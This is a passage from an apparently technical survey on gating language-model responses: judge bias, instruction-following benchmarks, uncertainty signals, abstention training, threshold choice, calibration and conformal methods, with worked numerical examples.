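The smallest models were close to guessing, which looks like a strong bias unless their judgments of other models' text are also checked. Larger models appear less biased in the uncorrected figures but more biased in the corrected ones. Gemma-2-9b's self-preference was even larger, at 22.9 points. Across all the experiments, about half of the effects were no longer statistically significant after the control. Having the judge reason before choosing did not clearly reduce the bias.

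This bias matters in a gate when the same model writes and judges the responses. If the judge raised the scores of all its own responses by the same amount, a higher threshold would correct for it. But if it raised the scores of bad responses in particular, the gate would accept some that it should reject. Using a judge from a different model family is an obvious precaution, although these experiments compared pairs of responses and did not measure how the bias affects single scores.

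### IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of whether judges can tell if a response did what the user asked. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator).

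Each instruction has a checklist of its constraints, about five on average. For example, an instruction might ask for a 15-line poem that doesn't use the word "happy". Language models drafted most of the checklists and people corrected them. Where a program could check whether a response met a constraint, it did. Otherwise, two people decided and a third checked their work. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints.

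The benchmark treats one response as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. It therefore does not rank a response that meets only a length constraint against one that meets only a tone constraint. People also removed pairs with other important differences, such as better writing in the response that met fewer constraints. This left 9,145 pairs. The better response is longer in 49.35% of them, so a judge gains nothing by favouring length.

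Wen and colleagues tested judges in two ways. With a checklist, the judge decides whether the response meets each constraint, and the score is the share it meets:

score = (constraints met) / (number of constraints).

A response that meets four of the five constraints on a checklist scores 0.8. Without a checklist, general language models compared responses to the same instruction in pairs, and a rating system from chess turned the wins and losses into a ranking. Dedicated reward models also used no checklist.

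The table gives Kendall's tau for ranking the responses to each instruction, averaged over the three types of instruction. The last two columns show how well the judges applied the checklist. F1 combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Judge | Tau with checklist | Tau without checklist | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated |
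|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.897 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | – | 0.133 | – | – |

Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best of the dedicated reward models. Its tau of 0.133 means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini-3-Pro with a checklist got about 80% right.

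Every general model did better with a checklist, and the weaker ones gained most. Some of the gain may come from the change of method, since the judges compared pairs without the checklist and checked single responses with it. A gate would have to use the checklist method anyway, because it has only one response to judge. It would also need a checklist for every new instruction, with nobody to correct the checklist, so a gate would probably be less accurate than these figures suggest.

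More computation helped to some extent. When GLM-4.6 checked each response five times and took the majority verdict, its tau rose from 0.422 to 0.484, but more votes didn't raise it further. Switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning reduced tau to 0.284.

### Why violated constraints matter most

The F1 for constraints met looks impressive for almost every judge, but it is nearly worthless as evidence. A judge that always reported "met" would be right for 74.6% of constraints and would find every constraint that was really met. Its F1 on those would be

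2 × 0.746 × 1 / (0.746 + 1) ≈ 0.85.

Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.845. A gate that relied on a judge that always answers "met" would accept everything, and only the judge's F1 for violated constraints, which would be zero, would show this.

A judge falsely accepts a response when it misses a violation. Suppose a judge with Gemini-3-Pro's F1 of 0.681 checks 1,000 constraints, 254 of which are violated. If it misses as many violations as it wrongly reports, it catches 173, misses 81 and raises 81 false alarms. For a response with one violation, the judge would have roughly a one in three chance of missing it. At DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 of 0.496, the chance is about one in two.

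F1 gives equal weight to missed violations and false alarms, but the two errors have different consequences when a judge's score decides whether to answer, so an operator choosing a judge would want to see the two rates separately.

Judges were better at checking numbers and formats than at checking style or whether a response suited a given role or situation. They ranked responses from stronger answering models less accurately, probably because those responses are better and more alike. A gate may therefore become less reliable when the operator upgrades the answering model.

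Judges failed worst when the operator's system prompt conflicted with the user's request. The system prompt should take priority, but judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user. Without a checklist, 14 of 16 judges did worse than guessing (a tau below zero) on a subset of instructions where such conflicts are common. GLM-4.6 had a tau of −0.568 and Skywork-Reward-V2 had −0.489. Only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) were above zero. If the same preference affects scores for single responses, a gate would tend to pass responses that break the operator's rules.

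### Ranking is not gating

The tau in IF-RewardBench compares only responses to the same instruction, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, so a tau of 0.609 does not show how well one threshold would work for all 842 instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2's tau of 0.133 also does not prove that it would be useless for deciding whether to answer, because its scores might still show which instructions the answering model handles badly.

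To test a gate, a researcher would pool all 6,011 responses, apply one threshold, and count how many of the accepted responses violate a constraint. The human labels make this possible, but Wen and colleagues report only rankings and F1. A checklist score of 1 always means that the judge found no violation, though a response that meets every constraint can still get its facts wrong. Lower scores are harder to compare, because failing one constraint out of two gives 0.5 and failing one out of ten gives 0.9, even if the second failure is worse.

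Judges that rank responses better also choose better ones in best-of-N sampling, but the benefit is modest. Wen and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 300 new instructions from a chat service and had the judges choose one without a checklist. The responses GPT-5-mini chose met 85.7% of constraints. Llama-3.1-8B had a tau of zero without a checklist, so it was in effect choosing at random, and the responses it chose met 79.6%, about 6 points less.

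### RewardBench 2 and newer models

The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is an easier test. It has 160 instructions with four responses each, and the judge has to find the one response that meets all the constraints in the instruction. A program can check these constraints, so they are fairly simple. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4%, GPT-5-mini 71.3%, DeepSeek-V3.2 68.1%, Skywork-Reward-V2 64.4% and GLM-4.6 51.3%.

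Skywork-Reward-V2 beats GLM-4.6 here by 13 points, yet GLM-4.6's tau on IF-RewardBench is twice as high, even without a checklist. The reward model seems to recognize simple constraints much better than complicated ones. Across 15 judges, IF-RewardBench scores predicted best-of-eight sampling results better than scores on RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks did, so IF-RewardBench is probably the better guide for a developer with demanding instructions.

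The strongest judges in these tests date from 2025. On their software benchmarks, He and colleagues also tried three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. None was consistently better than the older judges (GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large), and two methods that combine several judging agents did not help either. Ratings on these benchmarks are partly a matter of taste. Agreement among the nine human raters on code readability was only 0.23 (Krippendorff's alpha), so a better model has few shared judgments to match. Checking explicit constraints leaves more room for improvement, and larger models in the same family did consistently better at it.

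## Gating without a separate judge

A separate judge needs labels, training and an extra pass over every response. Ye and Ng tested three ways to get quality scores from the answering model instead. The table shows each score's average Pearson correlation with GPT-4's ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Signal | Extra work per response | 850 items | All 1,655 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 11.68 | 0.08 |
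| Agreement among samples | Three more responses | 41.12 | 40.19 |
| Self-rating | One more prompt to the same model | 11.46 | 11.00 |

Self-J reached 58.65 and 55.02 on the same items.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a response is according to the model that wrote it. If the response has T tokens and the model gave the t-th token a probability of pₜ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

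Perplexity is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. A response whose tokens all had a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. The model calculates these probabilities anyway, so anyone who can see them can compute perplexity without running another model. Its correlation with GPT-4's ratings ranged from 29 for Llama-2-13b-chat to −4 for Llama-2-70b-chat.

Likelihood is more informative when a question has one short answer. If a model is unsure whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, it splits the probability between the two names, so a low probability indicates doubt. But a birthday message can begin in many good ways. If 20 openings are equally likely, each has a probability of at most 5%, however good it is. A vague, canned reply may be far more likely than a good, specific one.

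Small but serious errors also barely change the average. Suppose every token in a 300-token response has a probability of 0.8, except for one wrong date with a probability of 0.1. The wrong date raises the perplexity only from 1.25 to 1.26.

Perplexity is a weak signal even for questions with checkable answers. *Circe* (Miao, Li et al., 2026) tested it on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 64% on mathematics and 57% on reasoning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gets 50%.

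The paper's own method, Circe, adds measurements from inside the network, such as whether the changes made by earlier layers point in the same direction as those made by later layers. It reached 77% on mathematics without generating more responses. But it needs access to the model's internal activations and some labelled examples from each domain to weight its parts.

### Agreement among samples

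A model that knows the answer should give much the same answer each time. Ye and Ng therefore generated K = 3 extra responses to each instruction and compared them with the original response y′:

agreement = (1/K) Σ S(y′, y′ₖ),

where S is the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings. If the three similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreement is 0.8.

This was by far the best of the three signals, and the result held when Ye and Ng added AlpacaEval. In a gate, the signal was competitive with UltraRM and with the judges trained on only one kind of label. According to *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Cole and colleagues similarly found in a 2023 question-answering comparison that agreement generally beat likelihood at choosing which questions to answer, particularly when the questions were ambiguous.

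Agreement between samples can be a misleading measure of quality. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in every sample, so the wrong answer gets a high score. Four good poems about autumn may have little in common and therefore get a low score. If agreement is measured with embeddings, two responses that differ only in a crucial number can also count as very similar.

Different models are less likely to share a misconception. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with other models. The combination reduced risk at almost every level of coverage, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of ambiguous questions, accuracy at 80% coverage rose from 59.5% to 60.2%. The method requires running several models, which is more work than running one judge.

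### Asking the model to rate itself

Without a reference answer, self-ratings had a correlation of only 1 for Ye and Ng's own 13-billion-parameter model and at most 16 for the others. Those models date from 2023, but stated confidence also did badly in Miao and colleagues' tests of somewhat newer models. Its AUROC on mathematics averaged about 45% and was 30% for Qwen2.5-14B, so that model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones.

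A better method, called P(True), is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "True" instead of a written score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True) with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. Its AUROC was 78% on the TriviaQA dataset and 65% on NQ-Open.

A separate call to the same model can also check the question. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes a tax system in which one call solves the problem while another looks for contradictions in the facts supplied. If the second call finds one, the system abstains. It abstained on 70% to 83% of contradictory problems, and the check lowered accuracy on sound problems by at most 5.1 percentage points.

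### Tests on instructions

Most of this evidence comes from questions with right answers. In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such signals can show that a response broke an instruction. They first used IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length. The signals were close to chance at separating responses that met the constraints from those that didn't.

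Part of the difficulty came from the benchmark. Responses that break an instruction may also differ in length or general quality, and either can change a score for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Heo and colleagues therefore built a more realistic version and a controlled version, which has obvious violations in its easy part and subtle ones in its hard part. The signals performed worst on subtle violations. Reading the model's internal states helped, but not enough for the more complex cases.

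Dong, Zhang and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that advanced models now score close to the ceiling on IFEval, so they provide few failures to detect. The paper instead tests whether a model still succeeds when the same request comes in slightly different forms. The requirements in *FireBench* (2026), a benchmark for business uses, include calibrated uncertainty, strict output formats and ordering.

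### Training a model to forecast its judge

A developer can also train the answering model to predict the score a judge would give. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* with a method called Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE). The model answers a prompt and then appends five whole numbers from 0 to 9, predicting the judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. SEE needs the judge, GPT-5.4, only during training.

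Training alternates between two phases:

1. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes eight responses to each prompt, each with its forecasts, and gets a reward based on the judge's scores.
2. **Masked distillation.** The developer takes these responses, replaces the forecasts with the judge's actual scores and fine-tunes the model on the score tokens alone. The selection covers high, middling and low scores as evenly as possible, because otherwise the model would see mostly middling ones.

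The first phase changes how the model answers, which makes old forecasts out of date, so SEE repeats the two phases 15 times. The reward in the first phase is

reward = 0.7q + 0.3c, with c = (1 − MAE/9)².

Here q is the average of the judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and MAE is the mean absolute error of the five forecasts. If the forecasts are missing or malformed, the reward is −1.

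For example, the untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle. It forecast scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and the judge gave 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The mean error is 3.4, so c is 0.39. With q at 0.41, the reward would be 0.40. The trained model described the rifle correctly and its forecasts were off by 0.8 on average, for a reward of 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues also use c as their measure of calibration. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning:

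| Test set | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone, about 5,000 prompts | SEE, 160 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

Before training, with only a few examples in its prompt, the model scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on the three open-ended benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already has most of the ability to predict a judge and that training brings it out.

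These figures measure how close the forecasts are to the judge's scores, not whether the two rise and fall together, so they are not correlations and are not comparable with Ye and Ng's 11.46. If the judge's scores were evenly spread from 0 to 9, a model that always forecast 5 would be off by 2.5 points on average and have a calibration of about 0.52, even though it gave every response the same forecast. Forecasts that were always exactly 3 points too low would correlate perfectly with the scores but have a calibration of only 0.44. The untrained model's results are therefore weaker evidence of a hidden ability than they appear. Zhang and colleagues compare them with random guessing, which is easier to beat than a well-chosen constant.

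The improvement from training is more convincing because it also appeared with Llama-3-8B and when two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored the responses. The rise from 0.504 to 0.609 means the typical forecast error fell from about 2.6 points to about 2.0. An error of that size could still put many responses on the wrong side of a threshold.

The judge had to score about 19,000 responses, because the model went through the 160 prompts 15 times and wrote eight responses per prompt on each pass. Reinforcement learning alone used roughly four times as many.

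Restricting the second phase to score tokens did not fully preserve answer quality either. When the team left out the reinforcement learning updates, calibration on Arena-Hard still reached 0.606, but answer quality fell from 0.568 before training to 0.472. The forecasts and the answers share weights, so training one can damage the other. With both phases, answer quality was slightly higher than before training.

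SEE is attractive for a gate because the forecast adds only a few tokens to each response. However, Zhang and colleagues leave its use for deferral decisions to future work. All their judges are also language models, so the results don't show how well the forecasts match people's opinions.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

An operator could also state the threshold in the prompt, but the small open models that Moon tested hardly responded to it. When the prompt did not offer "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

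A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where strict rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

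Moon then applied the threshold from outside, showing an answer only if its P(True) was high enough. P(True) first had to be recalibrated on labelled answers, because the raw values were too high. The table shows averages for 12 versions of open models:

| Threshold | Answered, threshold in prompt | Accuracy | Answered, threshold outside | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
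| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold changed coverage as intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to choose a threshold that limits the error rate, whichever uncertainty score is used. But Moon calibrated with labels from the same datasets as the test questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, which includes more obscure facts, the result at 0.75 was worse than never answering, under a scoring rule that penalises errors according to the threshold.

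### Training the model to abstain

Training can build abstention into the answering model. A common reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that this fixes the threshold. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is above zero only if p is above 0.5. An operator who needs 90% certainty would have to train with a different reward.

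The method, TIAR, estimates p, the model's chance of answering correctly, from its own attempts during training. If two of six attempts at a question are correct, p is about 0.33, and TIAR strengthens the training signal for abstaining by 1 − 2p, or 0.33. If most attempts are correct, the adjustment is negative and discourages abstaining. The adjustment changes sign at p = 0.5, so it reinforces the same threshold and doesn't give the operator a new one. In a single training run, TIAR beat the fixed reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that lack a proper answer.

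Moon tried to train a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

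Later training can also worsen abstention. *Solving versus Verifying* cites AbstentionBench's finding that fine-tuning for reasoning did so by 24% on average. In favour of training, Moon cites earlier work in which models trained for one penalty outperformed an outside threshold when the penalty for errors was high. Such training may suit a developer who knows the required threshold in advance and doesn't expect to change it.

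### When a separate judge is worth its cost

Terven and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They used Qwen3-14B and trained a selector, a judge that estimates from the question and answer whether the answer is correct. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. A program labelled the answers by matching them with reference answers. The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

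| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of four trained abstainers | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

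At a threshold of 0.65, calibrated P(True) and the selector each showed about 40% of the TriviaQA answers, so the error rates among the answers shown can be compared directly. The error rate was 23.0% with P(True) and 16.2% with the selector. At 0.85, P(True) showed only two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. Recalibrating P(True) on the selector's 8,000 labels did not improve it, so the selector's advantage came from learning from the answers themselves and not just from having more labels.

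The selector was also quick to train, with three runs taking 1.9 hours in total on one machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 runs that trained models to abstain. It is a small set of additional weights for Qwen3-14B, so the operator doesn't have to host a second large model.

A judge can also take less compute than sampling. For a 300-token response, Ye and Ng's agreement method generates three more responses, or about 900 tokens, whereas a judge like Self-J processes the response once. For Llama-2-70b-chat, a 70-billion-parameter model generates the extra responses, while the judge has 13 billion parameters. Sampling makes more sense for a system with little traffic, or for a developer who has no labels to train a judge on.

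For short factual questions, calibrated P(True) is a sensible first step, since it needs only one more call to the same model and a modest number of labels. In one of Moon's tests, 100 labelled answers were too few to beat never answering at a threshold of 0.75, but 200 were enough. A trained judge is worth adding if it lets the system show noticeably more answers at the same risk. The case for a trained judge is stronger with open-ended instructions, where perplexity and plain self-ratings were nearly useless and agreement did much worse than Self-J. However, these comparisons used old models and relied on GPT-4's ratings.

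The labels have to come from responses to instructions like those users will send. On NQ-Open, a threshold of 0.85 should have kept the selector's risk below 15%, but 33.8% of the answers it let through were graded wrong. Some of these were probably correct answers that the matching program failed to recognise. Even after a partial human review of the grading, the results did not establish that the selector was better than never answering. A developer whose only labels come from different material would do better to label a few hundred real responses before paying for a judge.

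## Setting the threshold and what the gate gains

The right threshold depends on how much a good response is worth and how much a bad one costs. Suppose a good response earns 1 − τ, a bad one loses τ, and withholding the response earns nothing, where τ is between 0 and 1. If the response is good with probability p, showing it earns on average

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

The gate should therefore show the response if p is above τ. Terven and colleagues scored all their methods this way. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so it takes nearly six correct answers to make up for one mistake.

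An operator can start from any payoffs. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general form of the threshold, which goes back to Chow:

τ = (W − B) / (G − B),

where G is the payoff for a good response, B for a bad one and W for withholding. If a good response is worth 1, a bad one costs 4 and withholding is free, τ is 4/5, or 0.8. If withholding also costs 0.5, perhaps because a member of staff has to answer instead, τ falls to 3.5/5, or 0.7. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, use the example of an exam that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, which makes τ 0.5.

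Across many instructions, the average earnings per instruction are

coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

Showing responses is therefore better than never answering only if the share of good ones among those shown is above τ. Ravikumar re-scored published 2024 results for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o answered almost everything, getting 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku declined most questions, getting 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong. Under the exam rule, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3 Haiku −14.5. A system that never answered would score 0 and beat all eight models, because none of them was right on more than 47% of the questions it attempted.

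The rule treats every response as either good or bad. If a response's value instead rises steadily with its quality, the operator can decide at what quality showing a response and withholding it would be equally good, and show only responses whose expected quality is above that level.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A judge's score is not a probability, so the operator needs labelled responses to convert it. Platt scaling fits the curve

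p = σ(a·s + b),

where s is the score, and a and b are chosen to make the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 9 and the fit gives a = 1.5 and b = −9. A score of 6 then means a 50% chance that the response is good. Solving for s gives the threshold on the original scale:

s = (log(τ / (1 − τ)) − b) / a.

For τ = 0.9 this is (2.2 + 9) / 1.5, or about 7.5.

Terven and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to fit such a curve to P(True), the answering model's own probability that its answer is correct. Average earnings on TriviaQA rose from −0.075 to +0.024 per question. The curve did not change the order of the answers, so the whole improvement came from a better cut-off. The original values were far too high, so the gate had let through too many wrong answers. The curve lowered P(True)'s Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome,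 from 0.314 to 0.189. Their trained selector needed much less correction, and its Brier score fell only from 0.161 to 0.154.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it assumes only that the probability of a good response never falls as the score rises. Suppose equal numbers of labelled responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the shares that are good are 40%, 60%, 50% and 90% respectively. The share falls between 6 and 7, so the method merges those two scores and assigns both 55%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression can correct irregular errors that Platt scaling misses, but needs more labels.

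Isotonic regression is also risky for judges that use few distinct scores. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared calibration methods on the combined verdicts of several judges and found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores bunched together. Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, was the most robust default. Isotonic regression can also bunch scores that had been spread out. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three language models graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts did. Isotonic curves fitted to 300 of the experts' scores raised the jury's scores, but the scale stopped at 5, so the jury's scores ended up closer together.

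A hundred labels can be enough to calibrate a judge for a narrow question. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a hundred labels reduced a judge's expected calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011 when it checked single steps of a solution. For open-ended instructions, one calibration curve may be wrong for some kinds of instruction, because judges shift their scores between prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fits to response length as well as the score, which improved the ranking because judges often favour long responses whatever their quality. Unlike a curve based on the score alone, a fit that includes length can change which responses the gate prefers.

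### Aiming for an abstention rate or a level of quality

Some operators know what share of responses they can withhold. If staff can handle a fifth of all requests, the operator collects recent responses, has the judge score them and sets the threshold at the score that a fifth of them fall below. This needs no labels. With 1,000 responses, the true abstention rate will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. But the method does not account for response quality. If the answering model gets worse and the operator keeps resetting the threshold to withhold a fifth, the gate will still show 80% of its responses.

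To aim for a target quality, the operator labels a sample of responses, sorts them by score and lowers the threshold as long as the accepted responses still meet the target on average. In the earlier example of ten responses, a threshold of 6 gave an average quality of 7.75 and a threshold of 5.5 gave 7.4, so an operator who wanted an average of at least 7.5 would choose 6.

The chosen threshold may have met the target on the sample by luck. If it only just met the target there, it will miss it on new responses about half the time. The methods with statistical guarantees described below add a margin to allow for this.

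### What a judge's accuracy buys

A simple model shows how much a gate can improve the average response. Measure quality and score in standard deviations from their means, and assume that together they follow a normal distribution with correlation r. A response with score s then has an expected quality of r·s. If the gate withholds the share a of responses with the lowest scores, the average quality of the rest rises by

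r · φ(t) / (1 − a),

where t is the score below which the share a falls, and φ is the height of the normal curve there. For a = 0.2, t is −0.84 and φ(t) is 0.28, so the gain is 0.28r/0.8, or 0.35r.

The table shows the gains, in standard deviations, for three judges. The first two correlations are approximately those that agreement among samples and Self-J have with GPT-4's ratings.

| Share withheld | r = 0.41 | r = 0.59 | Perfect judge |
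|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.40 |

These gains are modest. If the standard deviation of quality were 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, withholding a fifth of responses with Self-J would raise the average by about 0.4 points. An operator can make up for a weak judge by withholding more. Withholding half of responses with a judge at r = 0.59 raises the average more than withholding a fifth with a perfect judge, but users then get only half of the responses.

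The same model can also be used to estimate how many bad responses the gate catches. Suppose the worst fifth of responses are bad and the gate withholds a fifth of all responses. With r = 0.59, the gate catches about half of the bad ones, and their share of the responses shown falls from 20% to about 13%. About half of the responses it withholds are good enough to show.

The formula for the average assumes that scores are normally distributed and that average quality rises in a straight line with the score. The shape of the score distribution matters little: if the scores were spread evenly, the gain from withholding a fifth of responses would still be 0.35r, and the gain from withholding half would be 0.87r instead of 0.80r. The straight-line assumption matters more. With a judge that separates terrible responses from the rest but doesn't distinguish decent ones from excellent ones, the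 gain would be larger than the formula predicts at low abstention rates and smaller at high ones.

The value of r also has to be measured against the ratings that the gate is meant to improve. A correlation with GPT-4's ratings gives the gain in GPT-4's ratings, and the gain in users' ratings could be much smaller. The correlation must also be measured on the same mix of instructions that the gate will receive, since mixing easy and hard instructions can make it higher than it is for either kind alone.

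### Self-J's abstention curves

Ye and Ng measured the gain on their 850 test items by plotting the average GPT-4 rating of accepted responses against the abstention rate. Self-J's curve was consistently above the others, including those of judges trained only on similarity scores or only on self-ratings.

Agreement among samples was competitive with UltraRM, although its average correlation with GPT-4's ratings was only 0.41, compared with 0.53 for UltraRM. Under the normal model, withholding half of the responses should gain 0.33 standard deviations with agreement and 0.42 with UltraRM. The correlations varied between answering models, however, and for Ye and Ng's own 13-billion-parameter model, agreement's was slightly higher (0.45 compared with 0.44).

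Auto-J had an average correlation of 0.44, slightly higher than agreement's, but performed poorly when the abstention rate was high. A correlation reflects accuracy over the whole range of scores, whereas a gate that withholds 80% of responses depends only on which ones get the top fifth of scores. A judge can be good at spotting failures but poor at choosing those top responses. Ye and Ng don't explain Auto-J's weakness. One possible cause is ties, because if many responses share the same high rating, the gate can't pick the best of them.

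The curves show that Self-J, which leads in correlation, also leads when used as a gate, at least when GPT-4 rates the responses. An operator can't tell from the curves which threshold will meet a target on new instructions.

### Conformal Alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, describe a way to choose the threshold so that, on average, no more than a chosen share α of the accepted outputs are bad. They call this share the false discovery rate. The method works on a batch of m new outputs and has five steps:

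1. Collect outputs from the same model for which a trusted reference shows whether each one is good.
2. Split them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Use the training set to fit a predictor of whether an output is good. This does the job of a judge.
4. Score the n calibration outputs and the m new ones with the predictor.
5. For each possible threshold t, estimate the share of bad outputs among the new ones it would accept, and use the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most α.

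The estimate in the last step is

(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + bad calibration outputs scoring at least t) / (new outputs scoring at least t).

Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and 50 new ones, and α is 0.1. At a threshold of 7, three bad calibration outputs and 24 new outputs pass. Adding one for safety makes four bad outputs in 99, or about two in 50, so the estimated share of bad outputs among the new ones that pass is 2/24, or 8.3%. At a threshold of 6, seven bad calibration outputs and 31 new outputs pass, and the estimate is 4/31, or 12.9%. If no threshold below 7 gives an estimate of 10% or less, the gate uses 7.

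Gui and colleagues express the same procedure as a set of hypothesis tests. Each new output gets a p-value, which is small if few bad calibration outputs scored as high as it did. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to run many tests at once, then determines how many outputs to accept.

The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a poor one accepts few outputs. Self-J's score could serve as the predictor, and an operator who already had such a judge could use all the labels for calibration. The proof assumes that no two outputs have the same score, and adding a small random number to each score can ensure this.

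#### The experiments

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text. The answers came from OPT-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat, both now very old models. They counted an answer as good if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. The predictor was a logistic regression on P(True) and several measures of how similar 20 sampled answers were to one another.

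Averaged over 500 repeats, the share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed within the target at every level tested, from 5% to 95%. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, the gate accepted up to half of Llama-2's correct answers but almost none of OPT-13B's. Before gating, about three-quarters of Llama-2's answers were correct, compared with about half of OPT-13B's. A gate that accepted answers whenever P(True) was at least 95% exceeded the 5% target and accepted fewer of the correct answers.

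A few hundred labelled outputs were enough for the method. With 500, it used 350 to tune and train the predictor and 150 for calibration. More labels slightly increased the number of good answers accepted, mainly for strict targets, and made the results vary less between repeats.

Gui and colleagues also tested the method on generated chest X-ray reports. A program reduced each generated report and the radiologist's report to 14 yes-or-no findings, and the generated report counted as good if at least 12 matched. The method again met its target, but it accepted a smaller share of the good reports than of the good answers. A report that missed two serious findings could still count as good, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how "good" is defined. The team suggests using human evaluations instead.

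#### What "on average" leaves out

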